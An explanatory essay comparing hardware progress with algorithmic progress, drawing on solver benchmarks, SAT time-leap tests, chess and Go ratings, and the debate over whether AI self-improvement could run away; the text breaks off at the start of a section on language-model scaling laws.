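# Hardware progress, algorithmic progress, and how machine learning compares with human learning

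## The claim that software lags behind hardware

What a computer can do depends on its hardware, the chips that carry out calculations, and its software, the programs that determine which calculations to run. Both have improved enormously since the first electronic computers, but many people who work with computers have held for decades that chips get faster and cheaper on a steady schedule while programs improve slowly or not at all. The claim matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because forecasting AI progress from chip prices alone will give too high an estimate if software lags, and too low an estimate if software has been improving just as fast.

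### Compute, algorithms and training

Compute is the amount of calculation a task uses. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. An ordinary laptop performs many billions of them every second.

Compute became cheap largely because of Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip would keep doubling every year or two. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Around 2010 its new chips had more than a billion, which is a doubling about every 2.1 years. The law covers only transistor counts, but people also use the name for the steady fall in the price of compute. John Shalf uses it in this looser sense in *The future of computing beyond Moore's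 Law*, where he describes a doubling of performance roughly every two years for the same cost, power and chip area.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and two algorithms can reach the same answer in very different numbers of steps. Suppose a program has to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million names. It can read from the top, which takes about half a million steps on average. Or it can look at the middle of the list, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes at most 20 steps. The second method reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 25,000 on the same machine. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, which gives better results from the same compute or the same results from less.

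Most current AI relies on neural networks, and nobody writes out a neural network's behavior line by line. A programmer sets up a very large formula that turns an input (a photograph, a stretch of text) into an output (a label, a guess at the next word). The formula contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and at the start they have more or less random values, so the outputs are useless. Training fixes this with examples, the training data. The computer runs some examples through the formula and calculates the error, a single number for how far the outputs fall from the right answers. Then it works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and it nudges each one in the direction that lowers it. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $L(\theta)$ for the error and $\eta$ for a small step size, one round of training looks like this:

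$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the list of slopes of the error, one per parameter. The computer repeats the round many times. More parameters and more data usually reduce the error further, but both require more compute. For a typical network, the compute needed grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. So a neural network can improve because somebody spent more on chips or found a method (a better-structured formula, or a better rule for adjusting the parameters) that reaches the same error with fewer FLOP.

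### Where the claim came from

The best-known version of the claim is half a joke and comes from *A Plea for Lean Software*, by the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth (1995): "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." Programmers now call this Wirth's law, although Wirth credited it to Reiser and remarked that nobody can prove or refute rules of this kind. His serious point was about the size of programs. Around 1970 an interactive text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes. By 1995 editors needed about 100 times as much, for what Wirth considered the same job of inserting, deleting and moving text. Intel's main family of processors became 335 times more powerful in the 15 years to 1993, at about three times the price, and Wirth thought modern software would be unusable without such gains.

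Wirth blamed most of this on waste and had already tried to show that it was avoidable. Between 1986 and 1989, he and Jürg Gutknecht built Oberon, a complete working system whose core, including an editor and a compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions), took up less than 200 kilobytes. Oberon is decent evidence that programmers of the day knew how to write lean software and that vendors mostly didn't sell it. It is weaker evidence that the extra size of other software brought no benefit, because Oberon's basic system had no icons or graphics, which Wirth considered frills but many customers did not.

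Five years later, *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, turned the complaint into an argument about AI. Lanier mocked the idea that superintelligent machines were about to take over, joking that a Windows crash would probably save humanity. Lanier granted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but held that "our core techniques and technologies for software simply haven't kept up with hardware". For example, indexing all the files on Lanier's laptop for searching ran overnight, whereas ten years earlier it had taken about an hour on a laptop that was slower in every respect. The example is weaker evidence against software than it seems, because the newer disk held far more to index, and Lanier's own explanation was partly that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks.

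A year later, Lanier (2001) restated the claim more carefully in *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, writing that computers had become a million times better in half a century, while software had not kept pace and had often got worse. But Lanier now thought the important distinction was between things with simple connections to their surroundings, where Moore's law applies, and things with complicated ones, where it doesn't.

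The main target of all this was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had been predicting from the exponential growth of computing that machines would match human intelligence within decades. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, invited Lanier to go and use a fifteen-year-old computer. Programs respond slowly, Kurzweil argued, because users keep asking them to do more; if users froze their demands, faster chips would soon remove the delays. And what users got for their money had changed out of recognition. In 1985 a speech recognition program cost $5,000, knew 1,000 words and needed three hours of training by its user. In 2001 one cost $50, knew 100,000 words, coped with continuous speech and needed five minutes. (The comparison doesn't separate better methods from the much faster machines that the newer program ran on, so it can't say which of them deserves the credit.)

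Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that software was improving more slowly than hardware, a point often overlooked because Lanier had accused him of trusting in chips. Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. Over a decade, those rates give a factor of roughly three for software and a thousand for hardware. He also called sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI. The two disagreed about what would supply the rest. Kurzweil's answer was the human brain, a working example whose methods researchers could study and copy.

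Ten years on, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, attacked that answer. Allen was a co-founder of Microsoft, and the "singularity" of the title is the point, which Kurzweil put at about 2045, when machine intelligence runs away from human understanding. Extrapolating from chips would not do, they argued, because "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster". AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, sets out the steps of the argument:

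- Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
- That software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch.
- None of these is likely by 2045, because research of this kind does not speed up the way chips do.

The argument depends almost entirely on its last step. Allen and Greaves based that step on what they called a complexity brake, meaning that the more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialized theory they need to explain it. They also insisted that nobody could create the software without a deep understanding of cognition. That premise looks much less plausible now that neural networks have acquired so many abilities through training, without anyone having such an understanding.

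Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, objected within days that the charge of software being "stuck in the mud" was an old one, which a 2005 book had set out to answer. He also argued that the brain's design is contained in the genome, so it cannot hold more information than the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes after removing repetition. The brain's 100 trillion connections must therefore come from learning and a fairly compact plan that repeats itself massively. If this is right, the software of intelligence may be much shorter than the finished brain suggests, but that doesn't mean anyone will find it soon, since a short program can be very hard to discover. AI Impacts judged that the essay by Allen and Greaves did not give enough support to settle the matter either, because it described progress in words, without comparable measures of how fast brain science or AI was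 moving or how far each had to go.

### The opposite claim

Ten months before Allen and Greaves's essay, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) had argued the opposite of the popular view in a report to the US president, *Designing a Digital Future* (2010). On a single page headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", the council wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors.

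Their main example came from Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin. It concerned linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan (say, the cheapest production schedule) when all the costs and limits are simple weighted sums. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, one benchmark planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. In 2003 it took about a minute, an improvement of about 43 million times. Running time is the number of steps divided by the number of steps per second, so the improvement splits neatly into two factors:

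$$\frac{\text{old time}}{\text{new time}} = \frac{\text{old steps}}{\text{new steps}} \times \frac{\text{new speed}}{\text{old speed}} \approx 43{,}000 \times 1{,}000$$

Over those 15 years, processors improved by a factor of 1,000, doubling in speed about every 18 months, while the algorithms improved by a factor of 43,000, doubling in efficiency about every 12 months. Grötschel also cited a gain of about 30,000 times between 1991 and 2008 for mixed integer programming, a harder relative of linear programming in which some quantities have to be whole numbers.

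These figures come from one area of numerical computing. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, point out that the council's broad conclusion relied on data about linear solvers, so they surveyed a much wider range of algorithms. The advisers knew their evidence was lopsided. For speech recognition, translation and chess, they said only that the algorithms had improved greatly and that the gain was hard to quantify because so much of it was in quality rather than running time. *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (Computing Community Consortium, 2011) quotes Edward Lazowska, a computer scientist who helped lead the work on the council's report, acknowledging the same difficulty with nonnumerical tasks. He also pointed to AI's then-recent progress in language and vision as a sign that the same pattern held there.

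A few weeks after the report, the data storage blog StorageMojo raised a different objection in *Will Algorithms Leap Moore's Wall* (2011), which called the claim wishful thinking. It argued that a better algorithm for linear programming speeds up only linear programming, whereas a faster chip used to speed up everything. One reader described FORTRAN programs from 1979 that ran much faster on later machines without being changed, but had hardly sped up in the previous five years. Hardware progress had changed too, because single processors had nearly stopped getting faster. Manufacturers were putting several on one chip instead, which helps an old program only if somebody rewrites it. The blog's point about breadth still holds, since a 43,000-fold gain in one technique doesn't make a word processor any faster.

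### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Wirth's law is about speed in use, meaning whether the program on somebody's desk runs faster than the one it replaced. The presidential advisers were writing about efficiency, or whether a method does more with the same compute. Allen and Greaves cared about generality, or whether methods can handle a wider range of tasks, up to everything that people can do. The same product could support all three positions. For example, a factory's planning software in 2003 might have had a solver that needed 43,000 times fewer steps than the solver of 1988 and windows that opened more slowly than the old text menus, while still being unable to do anything except plan production.

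(Kurzweil's six-year doubling time doesn't fit any of these. It describes how much software a programmer can produce, which could rise for decades without the programs getting any cleverer.)

Of the three, only efficiency is easy to measure. A researcher runs the old method and the new one on the same problem and the same machine, then compares the times. For neural networks, researchers train one network with the old recipe and one with the new until both reach the same error, then calculate the ratio of the compute used. Speed in use is harder to measure because what people ask of their programs keeps changing, which leaves no fixed problem to time. Wirth thought a text editor with icons was still doing the old job, while Kurzweil thought it was doing a new one for its users, and timing the programs can't settle that disagreement. Generality is harder still because it has no natural unit,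 so nobody can say what it would mean for one AI system to be exactly twice as general as another. Researchers can count how many tests a system passes from a large collection, but the count depends on which tests they chose.

For this reason, nearly all the hard numbers on algorithmic progress measure efficiency, and they bear only indirectly on Allen and Greaves's claim. They are still relevant, because a cheaper training recipe lets a developer train a larger network for the same money, and larger networks have tended to handle more kinds of task. But algorithms can become much more efficient at one fixed problem without becoming any more general, as happened in linear programming.

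Efficiency figures compare one machine method with an older one, so they measure past improvement but give little indication of how much more is possible. Human learning provides an outside comparison. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a large language model trains on, and a teenager learns to drive in tens of hours. This suggests that learning methods much better than today's are possible, though the strength of the evidence depends partly on how much evolution has prepared the brain to learn before a child hears a first word.

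## How fast algorithms for well-defined problems have improved

Efficiency is easiest to measure on precisely stated problems whose answers anyone can check, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a road network. Computer scientists have worked on such problems since the 1940s and published most of what they found, so the record is unusually good. But even for these problems, the advantage of one method over another depends on the size of the problem.

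### Counting steps

Computer scientists compare algorithms by their asymptotic complexity, which is how the number of steps grows as the input grows. For example, a simple sorting method compares every item in a list of n items with every other, which takes about n²/2 steps. For long lists, the n² matters far more than the ½, so computer scientists drop the ½ and write O(n²). (Formally, an algorithm is O(n²) if, for some constant C, it never takes more than Cn² steps once n is large enough.) A faster method, merge sort, repeatedly splits the list in half until only single items remain, then merges the pieces back together in order. This takes about log₂ n rounds of merging, with about n steps in each, so merge sort is O(n log n).

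For a list of 1,000 items, n² is a million and n log n is about 10,000, so the better method takes about 100 times fewer steps. For a million items, n² is a trillion and n log n is about 20 million, so it takes about 50,000 times fewer. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the slower method would take about 17 minutes to process the million items, and the better one about a fiftieth of a second.

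Some algorithms take many more steps than n². If the number of steps doubles with every item added, written O(2ⁿ), then 100 items take about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40 trillion years on the same machine. Faster chips barely help, because a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more items in the same time. An algorithm whose steps grow as a fixed power of n (polynomial time) can make such a problem routine to solve, which no realistic improvement in hardware could do.

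### A survey of 113 problems

For their wider survey, Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 algorithm families, each a set of algorithms for the same problem. They included only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it had a lower asymptotic complexity in the worst case, meaning on the hardest input of a given size. The families had an average of only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm.

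For each family they worked out how many fewer steps the best algorithm needs than the first one, and spread the gain over the t years in between:

$$\text{yearly improvement} = \left(\frac{\text{steps}_{\text{first}}(n)}{\text{steps}_{\text{best}}(n)}\right)^{1/t} - 1$$

An improvement from n² to n log n over 40 years averages about 12% a year for n = 1,000 and 31% a year for n = 1,000,000. The hardware comparison uses SPECInt scores from 1978 to 2017. SPECInt is a standard set of test programs for processors, and its scores reflect both Moore's law and the other improvements in chips.

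| Problem size (n) | Share of families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Hardware improved faster than the median algorithm family at all three problem sizes, and the median family overtakes it only at about a trillion items. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large problems, in many cases because the best possible algorithm already existed. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because researchers replaced an exponential-time algorithm with a polynomial-time one. In 1971, for instance, two papers cut the time needed to build the best possible search tree from exponential to n log n.

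Yearly rates also make algorithmic progress look steadier than it is. The maximum subarray problem asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first algorithm, from 1977, took O(n³) steps, and by 1982 another took only O(n). For a million numbers, that reduced the steps by a factor of a trillion in five years. Nobody has improved on O(n) since, because any method has to read the whole list. Chips improved by a modest factor every year, which made their progress much easier to forecast.

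Ignoring the constants could overstate the gains from newer algorithms, because an algorithm with lower complexity may have a constant so large that it is no faster in practice. For example, the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 multiplies large enough matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps than ordinary methods, but its constant is so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of it or its successors. To check how common this problem was, they reconstructed the full step counts of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, usually from pseudocode in the original papers. The gains were nearly the same with the constants as without them. The remaining 35% may be worse, because the steps of complicated algorithms are harder to count, and such algorithms are more likely to have large constants.

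The survey did not cover two other ways an algorithm can improve, but later work by overlapping teams has covered both. One is using less memory, which matters because processors often sit idle waiting for data. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, found that nearly 80% of 118 families had made no progress on memory use since their first algorithm. There was less room for progress, since 84% of the families need working memory that grows no faster than the input. Where memory use did fall, it usually fell faster than memory chips sped up, but access speeds had risen by only about 3% a year since 2000.

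The other is approximation, which means accepting a slightly wrong answer in exchange for speed. The standard example is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took the equivalent of 136 years on one processor, while an approximate method handles 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the best one. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), who report these figures in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, checked 118 problems and found that only about a fifth had gained substantially from approximation. As with exact algorithms, the gains were enormous on a few problems and little or none on most.

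### Linear and integer programming

Worst-case counts can make an algorithm look better or worse than it is in practice. The ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation of it has performed well in practice. The dual simplex algorithm works extremely well despite having no polynomial-time guarantee. Sherry and Thompson's rules also count replacing one exponential algorithm with another as no improvement, on the grounds that both remain impractical for large inputs. That is fair for the worst case, but the problems airlines and factories need to solve usually aren't worst cases.

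An integer programming solver typically begins by ignoring the requirement for whole numbers and solving the easier linear program. If the answer is 2.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most 2 trucks and another with at least 3, and solves each. It keeps splitting, dropping any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Much of the progress in integer programming has come from avoiding branches, such as by simplifying the problem beforehand or adding constraints that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones.

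Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured the results of two decades of this work. They obtained commercial solvers from around 2001 that would still run and tested them on the same modern computer as solvers from around 2020, comparing the best old solver with the best new one on each problem. They estimated the hardware gain separately by running the same old code on a Pentium III from the turn of the century and on the modern computer.

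Koch and colleagues found that over the 20 years from 2001, hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for integer programming. Together, these gains made linear programming about 180 times faster and integer programming about 1,000 times faster, so an integer program that took a day in 2001 took about a minute and a half at the end of the period. The annual improvement was about 16% for hardware, 12% for linear programming algorithms and 22% for integer programming algorithms.

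Over the next two decades, algorithms for linear programming, the field that supplied the presidential advisers' example, improved less than hardware did. Koch and colleagues say that theoretical progress there was quite limited. Integer programming algorithms improved more than hardware, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the figures. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores at once, while most of the old ones could use only one, so some of the gain attributed to algorithms came from new hardware that only new software could use.

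The 16% for hardware is interesting in its own right. It is close to the 15% that Sherry and Thompson report for the median family at a million items, so hardware's lead over the typical algorithm may owe a lot to the faster chip progress of earlier decades. (The comparison is rough. Algorithms seem to have slowed as well, since researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades.)

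Gains on individual problems also varied widely around these averages. On a small problem called bell5, an old solver on the old machine searched 687,056 branches in 411 seconds. A new solver on the new machine searched 915 branches in 0.03 seconds, which is 13,700 times faster. On another problem, nw04, the speedup was only 33 times, little more than the faster chip alone would explain.

The averages leave out what Koch and colleagues considered the main achievement, which was solving problems that the old solvers could not. They could calculate a speed-up only for problems that both generations solved within a day. None of the old solvers could solve 149 of the 240 problems in the main benchmark collection, even on the modern computer, while the new ones solved those 149 in 104 seconds on average. Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed, so dividing a day by 104 seconds,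 which gives 830, does not measure the speed-up. Any speed-up that includes these problems depends on how the experimenter treats the failures. For the same solvers and problems, Koch and colleagues got a speed-up of 37 with a limit of one hour and failures counted as taking exactly an hour, 335 with a limit of a day, and 8,125 with a heavy penalty for each failure.

This helps explain why published figures differ so widely. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on integer programming, cites a speed-up of 780,000 between 1991 and 2015 from better solvers alone. That covers a different period from the factor of 50, including the fast progress of the 1990s, but the period can't fully explain the gap, because estimates for the same period also differ. Two analyses compared versions of one solver, CPLEX, from 1991 to 2007 on largely the same collection of 1,852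 problems. One found that speed roughly doubled every year, which compounds to a factor of tens of thousands. The other found an average speed-up of 68. The larger figure comes from gains between successive versions, whereas the smaller one compares the first version directly with the last under a time limit of 30,000 seconds. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within that limit, and the 2007 version solved 67%, so the limit probably hid much of the gain.

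*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the best-known record of steady gains in this field came from the chief executive of Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, who had an incentive to show a lot of progress. It adds that the time limit, by contrast, understated progress by making the early solvers look better than they were.

Progress has continued since 2020. None of the leading solvers that Koch and colleagues knew of could use graphics chips (GPUs), the processors used to train neural networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that linear programming increasingly uses them. The paper puts the combined gain from hardware and algorithms in integer programming since the early 2000s at a factor of between a thousand and a million, and attributes it to decades of small improvements rather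 than to any single technique.

### Old programs on new computers

A more direct way to compare hardware with algorithms is to run old software on a new computer and new software on an old one. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this for Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true or B is false", and the solver must find values that meet all of them or prove that none exist. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs and software.

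Early solvers guessed a value for one variable, worked out the consequences, and went back to change a guess when they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s, a new kind of solver replaced them. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a condition that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. This technique, called clause learning, keeps the solver from repeating the same mistake in thousands of places.

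Fichte and colleagues tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, giving each 200 problems with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. They used two computers, a Pentium III from 1999 and a server from 2019. Old software that still worked was hard to find. The source code of one solver, siege, seems to be lost, so they used a surviving compiled copy.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
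|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. When each team could use the best of its three solvers for each problem, both teams solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, which seems right for this test. They warned that other problems or solvers might give different results.

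Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems on average. New hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but both together added 138, so much of the software progress seems to have consisted of learning to use the new hardware. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition for SAT solvers, did worse on the 1999 machine than either of the other modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect this was partly because it was tuned for modern machines.

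A solver's gain from the new computer also depended heavily on its method. Fichte and colleagues ran a set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written versions of both the old and the new approach in the same style. The plain guess-and-backtrack version solved 6 problems on the old computer and only 4 on the new one. The version with clause learning solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. Backtracking solved 45 on the new computer when another program simplified the problems first, so clause learning wasn't the only thing that mattered. All six solvers in the main contest used clause learning. If the old team had consisted of plain backtrackers instead, the new software would probably have won easily.

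### Who keeps records

The broadest attempt to compare the two kinds of progress in practice was an earlier report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Measured in doublings, this means that if better chips doubled performance ten times, better algorithms doubled it another five to ten times.

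The evidence for this was patchy, as Grace acknowledged. About half of the progress in chess and Go programs seemed to come from hardware, though the data were noisy. Progress in physics simulations was also split roughly evenly between hardware and algorithms, but the examples came from a report apparently meant to win support for such simulations. In factoring, which means finding the primes that multiply to give a large number, the record had risen from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222. Researchers had also increased the computing time they used about ten-thousand-fold from 1990 onward, so Grace couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from algorithms. In machine learning, accuracy in percentage terms was improving more and more slowly, but this finding dates from just before neural networks transformed the field. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the 50 to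 100% estimate "with low confidence" and doesn't update it for anything after 2013.

Grace also found that progress was fairly smooth over periods of a few years, whereas the textbook algorithms improved in rare jumps. This is probably because a solver contains dozens of techniques and is scored on hundreds of problems, so one new idea changes its score only a little.

The bigger worry is selection, because people tend to study and advertise the problems on which progress was fast. SAT shows how large the effect can be. João Marques-Silva, one of the inventors of clause learning, collected examples to illustrate how quickly solvers had improved. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a gain of more than fivefold every year, though it is unclear what hardware was used. Grace then looked at industrial and handcrafted problems that had appeared in consecutive SAT competitions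 between 2007 and 2011, which nobody had picked to show fast progress. Solving times for those fell by about 19% a year, and Grace's overall figure for SAT is lower still, at 5 to 15%. Part of the gap could be a real slowdown after the 1990s, but the choice of problems must account for much of it.

In other cases, too, the measured rate of improvement tends to be lower when someone had less freedom to pick the example. Algorithms for the planning problem that impressed the presidential advisers doubled in speed every year, and Grace thought it very likely that Martin Grötschel had chosen it to show a large speed-up. The rate was 12 to 22% a year on Koch and colleagues' benchmark collections, and 15% a year for the median textbook family at a million items. These figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough.

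Benchmark collections can bias estimates of progress in both directions. Koch and colleagues note that developers had tuned the new solvers on some of the test problems, which exaggerates progress. Collections also tend to include problems that were difficult at the time, and these usually show the largest gains. In the SAT competitions, solvers got about 9% faster a year on problems that had taken under a second and 24% faster on those that had taken more than 100 seconds. But people rarely record problems that no current solver can handle, so the collections miss some of the cases where later solvers would have made the greatest difference.

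All of these fields also have a clear measure of success and people who compete on it, which most software lacks. Capable researchers worked on sorting, SAT and linear programming for decades, and linear programming also had paying customers. Grace suspected that easily measured qualities improve faster than vaguer ones, partly because the measurements guide the work. If so, a typical office program has probably gained efficiency more slowly than any of the solvers here, but hardly anyone has kept the old versions and timed them.

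## What a doubling of computing power buys

Solver times are easy to interpret because the answer stays the same and only the time needed to reach it changes. People judge many other programs by the quality of their output, such as how well a program plays chess or how accurately it forecasts the weather. Each doubling of compute usually improves that quality by a modest amount. If a chess program moves to a computer a thousand times as fast and plays only somewhat better, the gain is small because extra calculation improves chess play so little, not because the software is bad. A cleverer program that needed a thousandth of the steps on the old computer would have gained just as little.

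### Five histories

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of computing power and performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding (predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence) and oil exploration. For each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power C:

$$\text{performance} = a + b \log_{10} C$$

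Here b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. A doubling gives about 30% of that gain, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Variation explained by compute | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 73 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 74 points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 0.10°F | 94% | 22 |
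| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2.0 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 13 points | 85% | 33 |

In all five fields, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear improvement. The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017, but its average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell only from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

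If each player in chess had ten possible moves at every turn, a program would have to check 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. Each extra move multiplies the work by ten, so search depth grows only with the logarithm of compute. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height takes eight times the compute.

The evidence is much better for some fields than for others. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five systems. They had hoped to analyze four oil companies but kept only BP, and even the BP figure is shaky. The company's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase implies a gain of about 230 percentage points, more than any success rate can rise. The fit offsets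 this gain with an estimate that the growing difficulty of finding oil lowered the success rate by 14 points a year, so the result depends on two very large trends nearly canceling out.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that in most of these fields, computing power mattered at least as much as everything else put together. Their method can't quite establish that, because programs improved over the same decades as computers, and fitting a line to the history attributes to compute any algorithmic gains made at the same time. They reply that engineers have tested the effect directly (a weather agency can let a forecast that normally takes one hour to compute run for two and see whether it improves) and that owners paid hundreds of millions of dollars for bigger computers. These are good reasons to believe that compute helps, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

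### Hardware's share in chess and Go

The table gives Elo ratings, which chess officials use to rank players. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64% of the points in their games. Doubling compute has historically added 73 Elo points, enough to score about 60% against the earlier version.

Isolating the effect of hardware requires giving the same program more compute. Grace collected several such tests. In the 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson played versions of the chess program Belle against each other that differed only in how many levels deep they searched. Each extra level added around 200 rating points for versions rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and fewer above that. Searching one level deeper took six times the speed, according to another estimate. The two figures together imply a gain of about 260 points per tenfold increase in speed, close to the historical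 slope, but only for programs no stronger than the best of 1980.

The gain seems to have been smaller for stronger programs. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a newer operating system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. After subtracting the likely effect of the other changes, Grace attributed between 0 and 30 points to the doubled speed, although the usual rule of thumb on chess forums was 60. A later version of the program Rybka was rated about 200 points higher than the 2006 version on equivalent hardware. Grace credited hardware with only about half of the progress in chess because of results like these.

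That is well below the 88% in the table, and other evidence suggests 88% is too high. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a test indicating that a modern chess program could have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on an ordinary 1994 computer. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov a few years later, was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second.

Grace's estimate of about half for Go agrees with the 49% in the table. Go programs of the late 2000s chose moves by playing out many random games from the current position, so an experimenter could vary the compute by changing the number of games. Grace reports gains of about 100 points per doubling, which shrank as compute grew.

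### The chess curve and runaway growth

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton CITP in January 2018, used chess to question this. The ratings of the best programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had both grown exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, then a machine's rate of improvement would grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence I:

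$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto \log I$$

Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly like T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten claimed only that machine design could plausibly work this way, which was enough to show that the word "unquestionably" was too strong.

Readers objected that the straight line was a product of the Elo scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that an exponential version of the scale would make the same predictions about games. On that scale, a gain of 242 points becomes a fourfold increase in strength, and the straight line becomes an exponential curve. Felten kept the ordinary scale because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because it spaces their skill classes evenly, 200 points apart.

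That is a fair reason to use Elo for human players, but it doesn't help much with forecasting machine design. In Felten's equation, the intelligence produced by one round of design is the input to the next, so input and output must be in the same unit. In the chess data, the input is compute and the output is ratings. Grace had similarly suggested that the right measure for predicting self-improvement is probably the one that describes the inputs. On the exponential scale, Felten's own T log T curve becomes T to the power T, which is faster than exponential. So the chess curve shows that an explosion isn't guaranteed, but it is poor evidence that growth would be slow.

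In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of runaway growth rest on poorly supported assumptions. He notes that the number of transistors in the largest circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but computers plainly did not become 33 million times as intelligent. This seems right, although nobody has a scale that gives "33 million times as intelligent" a definite meaning.

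Chess ratings also have a ceiling, set by perfect play. A program that made one mistake in every two games would score at least 25% against a perfect player, which puts perfect play at most about 200 points above it. Felten cited research that put perfect play near 3,600, when the best programs were rated about 3,400 to 3,500. Faster chips and better algorithms can't add much to a program's rating when it is this close to the ceiling.

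### Scaling laws

The chess record mixes decades of different programs and computers. With language models, researchers can train the same kind of network at many sizes and measure the effect of compute alone. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, or loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as compute, data or model size grows.

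Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. With a good balance between model size and data, they found that

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

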